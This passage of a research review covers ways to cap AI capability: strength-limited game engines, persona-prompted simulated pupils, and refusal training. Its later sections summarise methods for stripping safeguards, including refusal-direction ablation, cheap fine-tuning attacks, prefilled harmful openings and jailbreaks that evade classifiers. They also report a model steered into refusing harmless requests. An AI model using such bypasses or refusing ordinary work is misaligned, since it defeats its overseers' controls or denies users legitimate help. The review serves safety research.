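An earlier method works much like Stockfish's handicap. In *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) let a strong program finish its search, then choose among the moves it examined with probability proportional to each move's visit count raised to a power z. If two moves received 80 and 20 visits, the program selects the first about 94% of the time when z is 2, 80% when z is 1, and 20% when z is −1. It also discards moves with very few visits. Varying z from −2 to 2 changed the program's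 strength by about 800 Elo points.

Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, wanted the program to make the mistakes of a particular rank. They trained a network on 495,000 games by players in 11 rank groups, from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan, to give every move a strength score. The training pushed the average score of each group above those of the weaker groups. When the program searches for a move, it then gives each candidate a priority of

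P − c × d

where P is the probability a policy network assigns to the move, d is the distance between the move's strength score and the average for the target rank, and c is a constant. A move that is too good for the rank loses priority, and so does one that is too bad.

Chen and colleagues' first version matched 52.87% of human moves, more than any other program in the study, but won at most 6% of its games against a common opponent, whichever rank they set. The network had learned only from moves that people play, so its scores were unreliable for the odd moves that a search also evaluates. They solved this by adding an artificial bottom rank made up of random moves.

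The corrected program matched 51.33% of human moves, while the older method based on visit counts matched 42.56%. It also played better at higher rank settings. Against its own 5-dan version, it won 73.6% of games when set to 9 dan and 4.0% when set to 3–5 kyu.

Because Chen and colleagues tested the program only against itself, the results show that the settings are in roughly the right order, but not that the 5 dan setting plays like a human 5 dan. Their chess version of the experiment suggests that the settings are too close together in strength. The top setting, for players rated 2400–2599, should score about 99% against the setting for 1600–1799, which is 800 points lower. It won 84.8% of games, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 points. The setting for 1000–1199 won 17.2% of its games against the same opponent, but a 600-point gap predicts about 3%. Settings labeled 1,400 points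 apart therefore differ by fewer than 600 points in play.

Since July 2024, KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, has offered a network trained to imitate humans, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*. The user can choose the rank it imitates. The release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare the network's predictions without search to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" and warn that these predictions are less accurate for high dan players. Allie had the same shortfall against strong chess players.

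The network may also be too weak at the bottom of the scale. In the forum discussion *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?*, a beginner who estimated their rank at 18 to 20 kyu reported routinely beating the 10-kyu setting. Another user blamed a shortage of games by weak players, which would force the network to extrapolate. The beginner's report is only one person's experience, and the settings may have been wrong, but a rank setting is bound to be less reliable where there is less training data.

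Developers may be able to check such labels without arranging thousands of games against people. Kuboki and colleagues combined Chen and colleagues' strength scores with the probabilities that imitation models of several ranks assign to a player's moves. From 20 games, their method identified a Go player's rank group correctly 92% of the time, compared with 84% for the strength scores alone. The improvement in chess was similar. However, they developed the method for human players, and a program may reach the same results as people with an unusual mixture of moves.

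### What weak training data guarantees

A model trained on players of every level learns strong play as well as weak play. Maia-3 runs on the user's own computer, and its installation page, CSSLab's *Maia-3*, lists the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the temperature among its options. A setting of 1500 is therefore just a target level and, as with Stockfish, it restricts only people who play through a website that controls the options.

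A model trained only on weak players' games offers more protection, because no setting can make it imitate an expert who was never in the data. But the rating of the best player in the data is still not a reliable ceiling. The proof that the model cannot outperform that player holds only if it samples moves in the proportions it learned, and anyone who controls the temperature can easily change those proportions. In the ChessFormer experiment, lowering the temperature raised the model's rating by up to about 500 points.

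Someone who has the weights can also add a search. Allie's search used predictions of who would win, learned entirely from the results of human games, so it needed no stronger engine to guide it. None of these studies tested such a search on a model trained only on players rated below 1000. The gain in skill might be smaller there, because such a model may also misjudge who is winning.

Further training removes any remaining limit. Monroe and colleagues trained a network with the same basic design as Maia-3 on games that Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine, had played against itself. The new network made Leela more than 100 points stronger, and versions of Leela that used such networks beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The design does not limit a model to human skill, and anyone can download strong games to train on. Training on them counts as teaching the model new skill,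 so it takes more work than changing a setting.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stress that the averaging effect removes errors but gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The right move must already appear in the data often enough to be the most common choice. Weak chess games meet that condition in many positions, since even poor players often find good moves. Removing a subject from the training data altogether is a stronger measure, because it removes the scattered right answers along with the wrong ones.

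## Telling a language model to perform at a lower level

The chess and Go models that imitate weaker players learned from large collections of recorded games, and few other skills have such records. Because language models follow instructions, a simpler way to weaken one is to ask it to act like someone less able, which takes a sentence or two and no training. Researchers call this persona prompting or role-play.

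Simulated pupils are a good test of the method because real pupils' scores on the same questions provide the target level. Test designers could also try out new questions on simulated pupils, and trainee teachers could practise on them.

### Asking for a fifth-grader

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The tests had 750 questions on 156 texts, nearly all of them multiple-choice or true-or-false. Balog and Bakken split the pupils into two halves by school class and used one half, which averaged 68.7% correct, as the target.

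They then asked six language models to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader, adding that such a pupil may not always answer correctly. The models scored between 0.956 and 0.985. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian made almost no difference for the two models they tested it on. Stronger models were worse at the role, with GPT-5.4 scoring higher than the smaller GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash scoring higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

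Real pupils also differ a great deal from one another, while nearly all the simulated ones had almost perfect scores. Balog and Bakken measured this mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the share of real pupils at each score, Q the share of simulated pupils, and M the average of P and Q. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution of scores and 1 if no score occurs in both. An invented example with three score bands shows how it behaves:

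| | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores | Divergence from pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| Nearly perfect model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.61 |
| Random guesser | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.23 |

The guesser is much weaker than the pupils, but its scores overlap with theirs more than the model's do. The same happened in the real data. Random guessing had a divergence of 0.518, lower than any of the six models, which ranged from 0.634 to 0.773. The other half of the pupils had a divergence of only 0.006. Random guessing's average score, 0.378, was slightly further from the pupils' average than any model's was, so its divergence was lower only because its scores were spread out.

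### Asking for several levels

Prompts that describe different levels of ability often produce the same performance. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models 379 algebra questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They asked the models to play five kinds of student, from near-expert to struggling, and the models scored between 96.8% and 100% in every role.

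In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 42 models to take a Cambridge English reading test as a low-, medium- or high-proficiency candidate. The prompts did not reliably make the models answer like candidates of different ability. The researchers used the answers to estimate how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and their limited success came mainly from differences between the models, not from the assigned levels. They deliberately kept the prompts minimal and acknowledge that more detailed ones could lower the scores more directly.

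But more detail does not always help. *PS2* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested small Llama models on school mathematics with three, five and seven levels of ability. With finer divisions, simulated pupils at a lower level sometimes outscored those at a higher one. When the prompts listed what each pupil knew, the pupils meant to be weakest had the highest accuracy.

Models have a similar problem with writing. In *SWIM* (2026), Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4 imitated the content of pupils' essays more closely than their organisation, word choice, sentence fluency and mechanical errors.

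### Competence leakage

Researchers use the term "competence leakage" for when a model shows more knowledge or skill than its assigned role allows. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that it happens because a model cannot "unknow" what it has learned. A child who has never learned to borrow in subtraction cannot use the method, but a model playing that child has to suppress it while working out an answer, and the knowledge still shapes what the model writes. Developers also train models to be correct and helpful, which conflicts with playing a less capable role.

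Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether models can hold on to a pupil's mistake. Suppose a pupil works out 82 − 25 as 63 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. An explanation of borrowing should help, but advice about some unrelated mistake should not, and neither should hearing only that the answer is wrong. Do and colleagues gave each model a pupil's wrong answer, followed by one of these three kinds of feedback, and counted how often it switched to the right answer. Their selective flip score is

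SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

where F_T is the rate of switching after feedback on the actual mistake, F_M the rate after feedback on a different mistake, and F_G the rate after "that's wrong" or similar. A convincing pupil would score well above zero. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched 96%, 94% and 93% of the time, for a score of about 0.02. None of the seven models scored above 0.14, even when the prompt told them to consider whether the feedback was relevant.

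The test was somewhat harsh, because the prompt gave the wrong answer without naming the misconception behind it. But several models, especially the stronger ones, could explain the mistake in a way that fitted the misconception, and still abandoned that misconception as soon as they received feedback. One model corrected itself using a rule about absolute values that appeared only in feedback it had not been given. This is consistent with the models solving the problem again from their own knowledge. Fine-tuning on examples of appropriate responses raised one small model's score by as much as 0.555, so a model can learn to play the role more consistently.

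Leakage also grows in conversation. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, each with at least one reply that did not fit the pupil's profile. In the three lessons, 37%, 67% and 55% of these replies used knowledge or methods the pupil was not supposed to have. They then replayed some of these leaks with GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original conversations. In a subtraction lesson, leaks recurred 62% of the time when the model received only the teacher's question, but about 90% of the time when it also received the earlier conversation. A test of separate questions can therefore underestimate leakage.

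Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally leaked less, which seems to contradict the reading-test results. One possible reason is that their prompts specified what the pupil knew and which mistakes to keep making, while Balog and Bakken's prompt gave only an age and a grade. A stronger model may be better at following explicit limits but no better at guessing unstated ones. Xu and colleagues also picked cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, which may have made it look worse than the other models. More reasoning did not reliably reduce leakage, and in conversations GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more with high reasoning effort than with none.

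### Prompts can also make a model too weak

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (*HACHIMI-II*, 2026) had the model Qwen3.5-397B role-play test-takers and compared its scores with those of real ones on three tests. On third-grade mathematics questions in Chinese, the simulated pupils scored about 0.50, while the real ones averaged 0.83. On the science section of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, the simulated candidates scored about 0.82 and the real ones 0.39.

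Competence leakage explains only the second result, though Jiang and colleagues attribute both to it. A model of this size can presumably solve third-grade problems, so its low score in the first result probably means that it overestimates how often children get them wrong. With a role-play prompt, the model must infer the skill level from the role, and its estimate can be too high or too low.

Role-play can also match the real average by luck. On mathematics questions from Eedi, an online learning platform, simulated pupils scored about 0.59 when the model had no information about individual pupils, close to the real average of 0.57. But the weakest third of the real pupils scored 0.34 and the strongest third 0.81, while both simulated groups scored 0.59. Giving the model each pupil's previous answers separated the simulated groups only slightly.

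### Limiting what the model can read

Balog and Bakken's remedy, the Cognitively Bounded User Simulator (CBUS), restricts the information available to the model. In the main version, the model reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The program then removes the text, and the model, still in the role of a fifth-grader, answers the questions with access only to those facts. If none of them answers a question, the model has to guess or rely on general knowledge. Balog and Bakken based the limit on research suggesting that adults can hold about four items in working memory, and children of this age no more than that.

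This brought the average score to within 0.031 of the pupils' for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and within 0.037 for Llama 3.3 70B. The largest gap was 0.129, for GPT-5.4. Divergence fell to between 0.086 and 0.188 across the six models, much lower than with random guessing.

In another version, the model received each question before choosing two relevant facts. Its average was still off by 0.226 to 0.281, presumably because two well-chosen facts are usually enough to answer a question. Nearly 90% of the questions required pupils only to find information in the text.

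The main version's improvement seems to come from losing information, whether or not the process resembles a child's memory. When Balog and Bakken had two models list 12 facts and kept four at random, the results were about as good as the main version's.

But the simulated pupils still struggled with different questions from the real ones. Question difficulty correlated at 0.895 between the two halves of the real pupils. The main version of CBUS correlated with real pupils at between 0.224 and 0.377, lower than the 0.409 for random guessing. Guessing may do relatively well here because questions that require ticking several boxes correctly are hard for guessers and children alike. The version that chose facts for each question did somewhat better, with correlations of up to 0.455.

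If only the average matters, a much cruder method works. Balog and Bakken took a model's ordinary role-play answers and changed some of the correct ones to wrong ones at random. If the model's accuracy is a₀ and the target is a*, the program spoils each correct answer with probability

(a₀ − a*) / a₀

For Llama, this is (0.966 − 0.687) / 0.966, or about 29%. The resulting average was within 0.001 of the target, and the divergence was about as low as with CBUS, but the added mistakes were unrelated to how hard the questions were. Telling the model to get 65–70% of the questions right was less reliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 0.073 of the pupils' average, but the instruction had little effect on Llama.

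### Predicting a particular pupil's answer

HACHIMI-II, Jiang and colleagues' own method, prompts the model to predict what a particular pupil will do rather than to act as that pupil. Predicting a mistake requires knowing the correct solution and where the pupil is likely to depart from it, so the model can use its knowledge instead of suppressing it.

One of their examples is a question about a student who walks 300 metres to a town at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The journey takes 30 minutes out and 20 minutes back, so the average speed is 600/50 = 12 metres a minute. HACHIMI-II handles the question in four steps:

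1. It summarises the pupil's 30 earlier answers, which were 80% correct overall but only 43% correct on word problems. It adds background on confidence and habits from a similar pupil in a large collection of invented profiles.
2. It predicts how the pupil will approach this question. Here, it expects the pupil to work out the two travel times correctly but then average the two speeds.
3. Fixed rules turn the prediction into limits on the answer, such as one step of reasoning and no more than three sentences.
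4. The model writes the answer within those limits, and the program checks it and requests a new one if it breaks them.

The simulated pupil answered 12.5. The real pupil also got the question wrong, while all three role-play methods answered 12.

Across the three tests, HACHIMI-II's averages were close to the real ones:

| Test | Real average | HACHIMI-II average | Weakest third, real and simulated | Strongest third, real and simulated |
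|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade mathematics | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.74 and 0.74 | 0.93 and 0.92 |
| Eedi mathematics | 0.574 | 0.593 | 0.34 and 0.42 | 0.81 and 0.75 |
| ENEM science | 0.394 | 0.384 | 0.22 and 0.15 | 0.61 and 0.68 |

Jiang and colleagues also compared the spread of scores using the Wasserstein distance. They ranked the real and simulated pupils separately by score, then averaged the gaps between pupils of the same rank. The distance was 0.039 for third-grade mathematics, 0.046 for Eedi and 0.169 for ENEM, compared with 0.327, 0.119 and 0.409 for the best role-play results. The ENEM distance of 0.169 means that simulated candidates' scores differed from those of real candidates of the same rank by an average of 17 percentage points, even though the two groups' average scores nearly matched.

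HACHIMI-II was much worse at predicting a given pupil's answers than at reproducing a group's level. It and the real pupil were both right or both wrong on 75% of the third-grade questions, 61% of the Eedi questions and 63% of the ENEM questions. A simulator that always answered correctly would have agreed with the real third-graders 83% of the time, and one that always answered incorrectly would have agreed with the real ENEM pupils 61% of the time.

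Most of the improvement came from predicting how the pupil would approach the question. Removing that step raised the ENEM average from 0.384 to 0.802, almost as high as with role-play, while removing the fixed rules that enforced the prediction raised it only to 0.481.

HACHIMI-II also reproduced more of the mistakes that real pupils made in tutoring conversations. In one set of conversations, it reproduced 31.5% of the pupils' mistakes with the same type of knowledge, step and cause, according to a judging model. In another set, from Khan Academy, it reproduced 56.5%, but about two-thirds of its mistakes occurred where the real pupil had not made one.

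### Setting the level outside the prompt

Other methods also avoid relying on the model to choose its own level. An and colleagues give a simulated pupil a probability of knowing each of 864 facts and procedures from an algebra textbook. For each question, a program uses these probabilities to decide at random whether the pupil knows what is needed, and the language model only writes an explanation to match. Accuracy rose from 44.1% for the weakest profile to 85.2% for the strongest. The profiles were invented, so the results show that the method can control the level, but not that it matches real pupils.

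Liu and colleagues instead blend two models, a strong one and a weaker one fine-tuned to make plausible mistakes. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit. The method combines the two models' logits:

z = (1 − p) × z_weak + p × z_strong

Suppose the strong model scores the right answer 3 and the wrong one 0, which makes the right answer 95% likely. The weak model scores them 0 and 1, which makes the right answer 27% likely. With p at 0.5, the blended scores are 1.5 and 0.5, and the right answer is 73% likely. To reach a target accuracy, the operator tests several values of p and keeps the one that comes closest. In tests, higher settings consistently gave higher accuracy, even with seven levels.

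Training a model on a particular person's records can produce a closer imitation. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a shared model on many chess players, then separate models for 30 others. These models correctly predicted 51% of their players' moves, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the player's role and 45% for Maia-2, a chess model that takes a player's rating as an input.

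### The full skill is still there

These methods can set a target level, but most of them leave the model itself fully capable, and someone can restore its full performance without training. CBUS withholds a text without changing the model, so the operator can put the text back. A user who can type freely could also paste the missing passage into a question. HACHIMI-II depends on the model knowing the right answers, and the operator can ask for them directly. In Liu and colleagues' method, setting p to 1 restores the strong model.

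When a model is limited only by ordinary role-play, a user may be able to recover the skill almost immediately just by sending messages. In Do and colleagues' experiments, each of the five Qwen and GPT-OSS models gave the right answer at least 92% of the time after being told only that its previous answer was wrong. The external checks in HACHIMI-II might make this harder, but Jiang and colleagues tested it on recorded questions and conversations, not on users trying to get around the limits.

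Another approach is to start with a model that is no more capable than the role requires. *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students* (Que, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each simulated student a model of similar ability, and other researchers have tried to make novices by unlearning. Users can't prompt a weak model into showing expertise it doesn't have. But the model will probably be weak at other things too, which makes it a poor substitute for one that should be excellent in general and mediocre only at virology.

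## Refusal training: withholding a skill without reducing it

To keep a model from helping people build weapons, developers usually train it to refuse certain requests without trying to remove its knowledge. This refusal training is part of post-training. In its basic form, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for refusing such requests and helping with the rest.

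OpenAI uses a more elaborate method for its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. An existing model first answers each request with the relevant safety policy added to the prompt. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The new model then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers without the policy in its prompt.

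None of this training targets the skill itself. To test what happens to the skill, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects, because marking answers about real weapons takes an expert. Before this training, Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, solved 93.9% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. After fine-tuning on 8,790 examples, it refused 95.5% of the problems. A second round of fine-tuning, on ordinary questions and answers, restored nearly all of its accuracy. That round might have taught the model some mathematics, but another version of the experiment involved no training. The researchers told the model to refuse mathematics in its system prompt, and a further instruction to answer restored its full accuracy.

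A refusing model's test score is therefore a poor measure of its ability. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scored zero on a written test about biological threats because it declined to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to comply and to do better at biology, and it then outscored human experts on the same test. Some of that gain was new skill. They also trained a version only to stop refusing, and it refused near 0% of the time and kept its general capabilities.

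The withheld information also remains readable inside the model. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) fitted simple linear formulas, called probes, to models' internal activity. Models tend to refuse to state a country's average IQ, but the probes predicted the figures they gave once their refusals had been bypassed, with correlations above 0.8. Some probes fitted before post-training still worked afterwards, which suggests that the training had not moved the information within the model.

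### Full strength or nothing

Refusal training can lower a model's average score without giving it an intermediate level of skill. Suppose a model answers 90% of virology questions correctly when it tries, and training makes it refuse 40% of them at random. Its score falls to 54%, but it still answers 90% of the remaining questions correctly, and a user may be able to get answers to the refused ones by rewording them.

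Small changes in wording can determine whether a model refuses. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI asked o3, one of the company's earlier reasoning models, for the same technical figures about igniting a firework composition from a distance, worded in two ways. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it sounded slightly more like a plan.

OpenAI's alternative, which it used in GPT-5, is the nearest thing to an intermediate level. The model can answer in full, refuse, or give a "safe-completion", a general answer without the details that would make it dangerous. During reinforcement learning, each answer earns the reward

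r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Some invented scores show which answer the training favours when a request is risky but has legitimate uses:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with some details missing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
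| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

In a comparison of two otherwise identical models, the one trained this way answered such dual-use requests more safely than the one trained to refuse, and was about as safe on openly malicious requests. But the method limits how much detail the model gives without reducing what it knows, so the model is more like an expert who leaves things out than a person of moderate ability.

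The amount a refusal-trained model leaves out is also inconsistent. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on sets of requests that kept the task the same but varied the apparent intent. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently within a set, sometimes changed their behaviour after a minor rewording, and sometimes gave unsafe answers even when they answered only in general terms.

### The first few tokens

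Much of the difference between a model that refuses and one that complies lies in how the answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with the pretrained models they came from. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and went through the answers token by token. At each position k, they measured how far the two models disagreed about what should come next, using the KL divergence:

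D_k = Σ P_k(v) log₂ [P_k(v) / Q_k(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. P_k(v) and Q_k(v) are the probabilities that the refusal-trained model and the pretrained model, respectively, give to v. Suppose only two tokens are plausible at the start, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the trained model gives the refusal 95% and the pretrained model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 3.8 bits. If the two models later give some token 62% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.001 bits.

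In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. Training had changed how the models begin an answer to a harmful request but had little effect on the rest of the answer. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers made the pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with a standard refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The refusal-trained Llama model went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time when its answer already contained the first five tokens of a harmful reply, and 57.0% of the time when it contained the first 40.

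Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

Their first remedy was to supply the missing examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and half the time it came after between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The share of harmful answers fell in every test that left the weights alone:

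| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens into a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty tokens into a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prompts found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's usefulness fell only slightly, but it was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

The pattern has persisted since Llama-2. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and proposes training the model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. The shallowness seems to affect the model's behaviour more than its ability to recognise harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that an internal signal separating harmful answers from harmless ones becomes clearer as the answer goes on, and used it to trigger refusals partway through.

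### A single direction

Refusal also has a simple form in the model's internal activity. A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models comply with most harmful requests.

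Erasing the direction hardly affected the models' skills. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K and from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The consistent exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the largest models of each family lost 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models learn to refuse.

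Anyone with the weights can make this change permanent. It requires no examples of harmful answers and no further training, and it costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. After the change, Llama-2 70B still complied with only 4.4% of the requests in one set of tests when its default standing instructions were in place, compared with 62.9% when the researchers left them out. But someone who runs the model can also leave them out.

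Later research suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identified distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds and refusing because the question is too vague. Pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but erasing directions left other components of refusal in place.

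These findings suggest that describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. Even so, the withheld answers are no harder to recover, because removing the direction that Arditi and colleagues found was enough to bring back most of them.

### How little training it takes

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, and researchers showed in 2023 that this takes little data or money. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Yang and colleagues used about 100 examples, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 in computing, and Zhan and colleagues did the same to a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that even common, harmless training data weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent.

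Qi and colleagues (2024) showed how quickly this happens by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, in batches of 64. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six updates are fewer than four passes through the 100 examples, far too little training to teach a model a subject it does not know.

The largest changes were again in the first few tokens, which suggested a second remedy. Qi and colleagues multiplied the normal training signal for each token by a weight:

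w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old is the probability that the original model gave the token, p_new is the probability that the model being trained gives it, and β sets how strongly the method resists change. The weight w starts at 1. If a token's probability has risen tenfold, w is about 0.02 when β is 2 but 0.89 when β is 0.1. The researchers set β at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

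A company that sells fine-tuning could use this method because it runs the training itself. It must also protect against harmless-looking data, because filtering uploads for harmful material may not be enough. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, reduced the safety scores of 16 models by about 50 percentage points on average without using any harmful examples. They used 1,000 examples for the 13 open-weight models and a larger set for the three commercial ones. The score of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the commercial models, fell from 99.6% to 54.0% on one test. They did not try to preserve the models' other abilities, so these figures show that the models refused less often, but not that their answers were good.

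In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did check whether models kept their abilities after an attack. They attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and tried 40 training configurations for each attack on each model. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

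The limit on lost ability makes this result more convincing. Without it, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test, so its answers to harmful requests might have been useless. Larger models were no harder to change. With 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

Defences have made refusals last longer, but mainly against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster did little against the full-strength attack. TAR, which simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst score of one Llama model by 0.12, but the model's score on the knowledge test had fallen from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

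Developers of defences also tend to report better results than outsiders do. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers often claim their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, while the best result under outside testing was several hundred. Some developers use much easier tests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tests its defence on models fine-tuned on 10 harmful examples.

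Most people with access to weights don't need to train a model to remove its refusals, because they can download one with its safeguards already removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Refusal training therefore does little to restrict anyone who has the weights, and unlearning largely shares this weakness.

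### The jailbreak tax

Refusals are more useful against people who can only send prompts. In the tests Arditi and colleagues used, plain harmful requests succeeded at most 0.5% of the time with the Llama-2 models and 9.5% with the Qwen models, so a user who asks once and gives up usually gets nothing. A more determined user has to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer what it would normally refuse. Closed models often also have classifiers that screen requests and answers.

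A jailbreak may also make the answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax and define it as

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the share of questions the model gets right before any refusal training. JailUtil is the share it gets right under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. The jailbreak tax is the drop from BaseUtil to JailUtil as a percentage of BaseUtil, so if a model's accuracy falls from 93.9% to 7.5%, the tax is 92%.

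That was roughly the largest tax measured, for one jailbreak on school mathematics. Other jailbreaks had a far smaller tax, and fine-tuning had almost none. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose refusals came from Anthropic's own safety training, the tax reached 26% on mathematics problems reworded to involve crimes and weapons. A jailbreak's success at getting answers did not predict how good those answers were. The tax can cap the skill available to a user limited to prompts, but nobody chose the level of that cap, and a better jailbreak may remove it.

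Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, using its maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. However, Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

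The choice of jailbreaks may explain the disagreement. Many of those in the Anthropic study made the question hard to read, and weaker models often couldn't decipher it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking with each jailbreak and kept the best score, as a patient attacker would, so their figures are the better guide to what current models retain.

The tax was larger where questions required more reasoning. It averaged 21.8% across all the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% under some of the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks therefore preserve a model's knowledge better than its ability to carry out long tasks.

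Even that protection may not hold against the best attacks. The strongest jailbreak in the study needs only an automated search using prompts, with no access to the weights. It evaded Anthropic's classifiers 92–100% of the time, and Opus 4.6 lost just 2% of its accuracy on the science questions. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks to weaken a model when arguing that it is safe to release.

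## Password-locked models and what fine-tuning leaves in place

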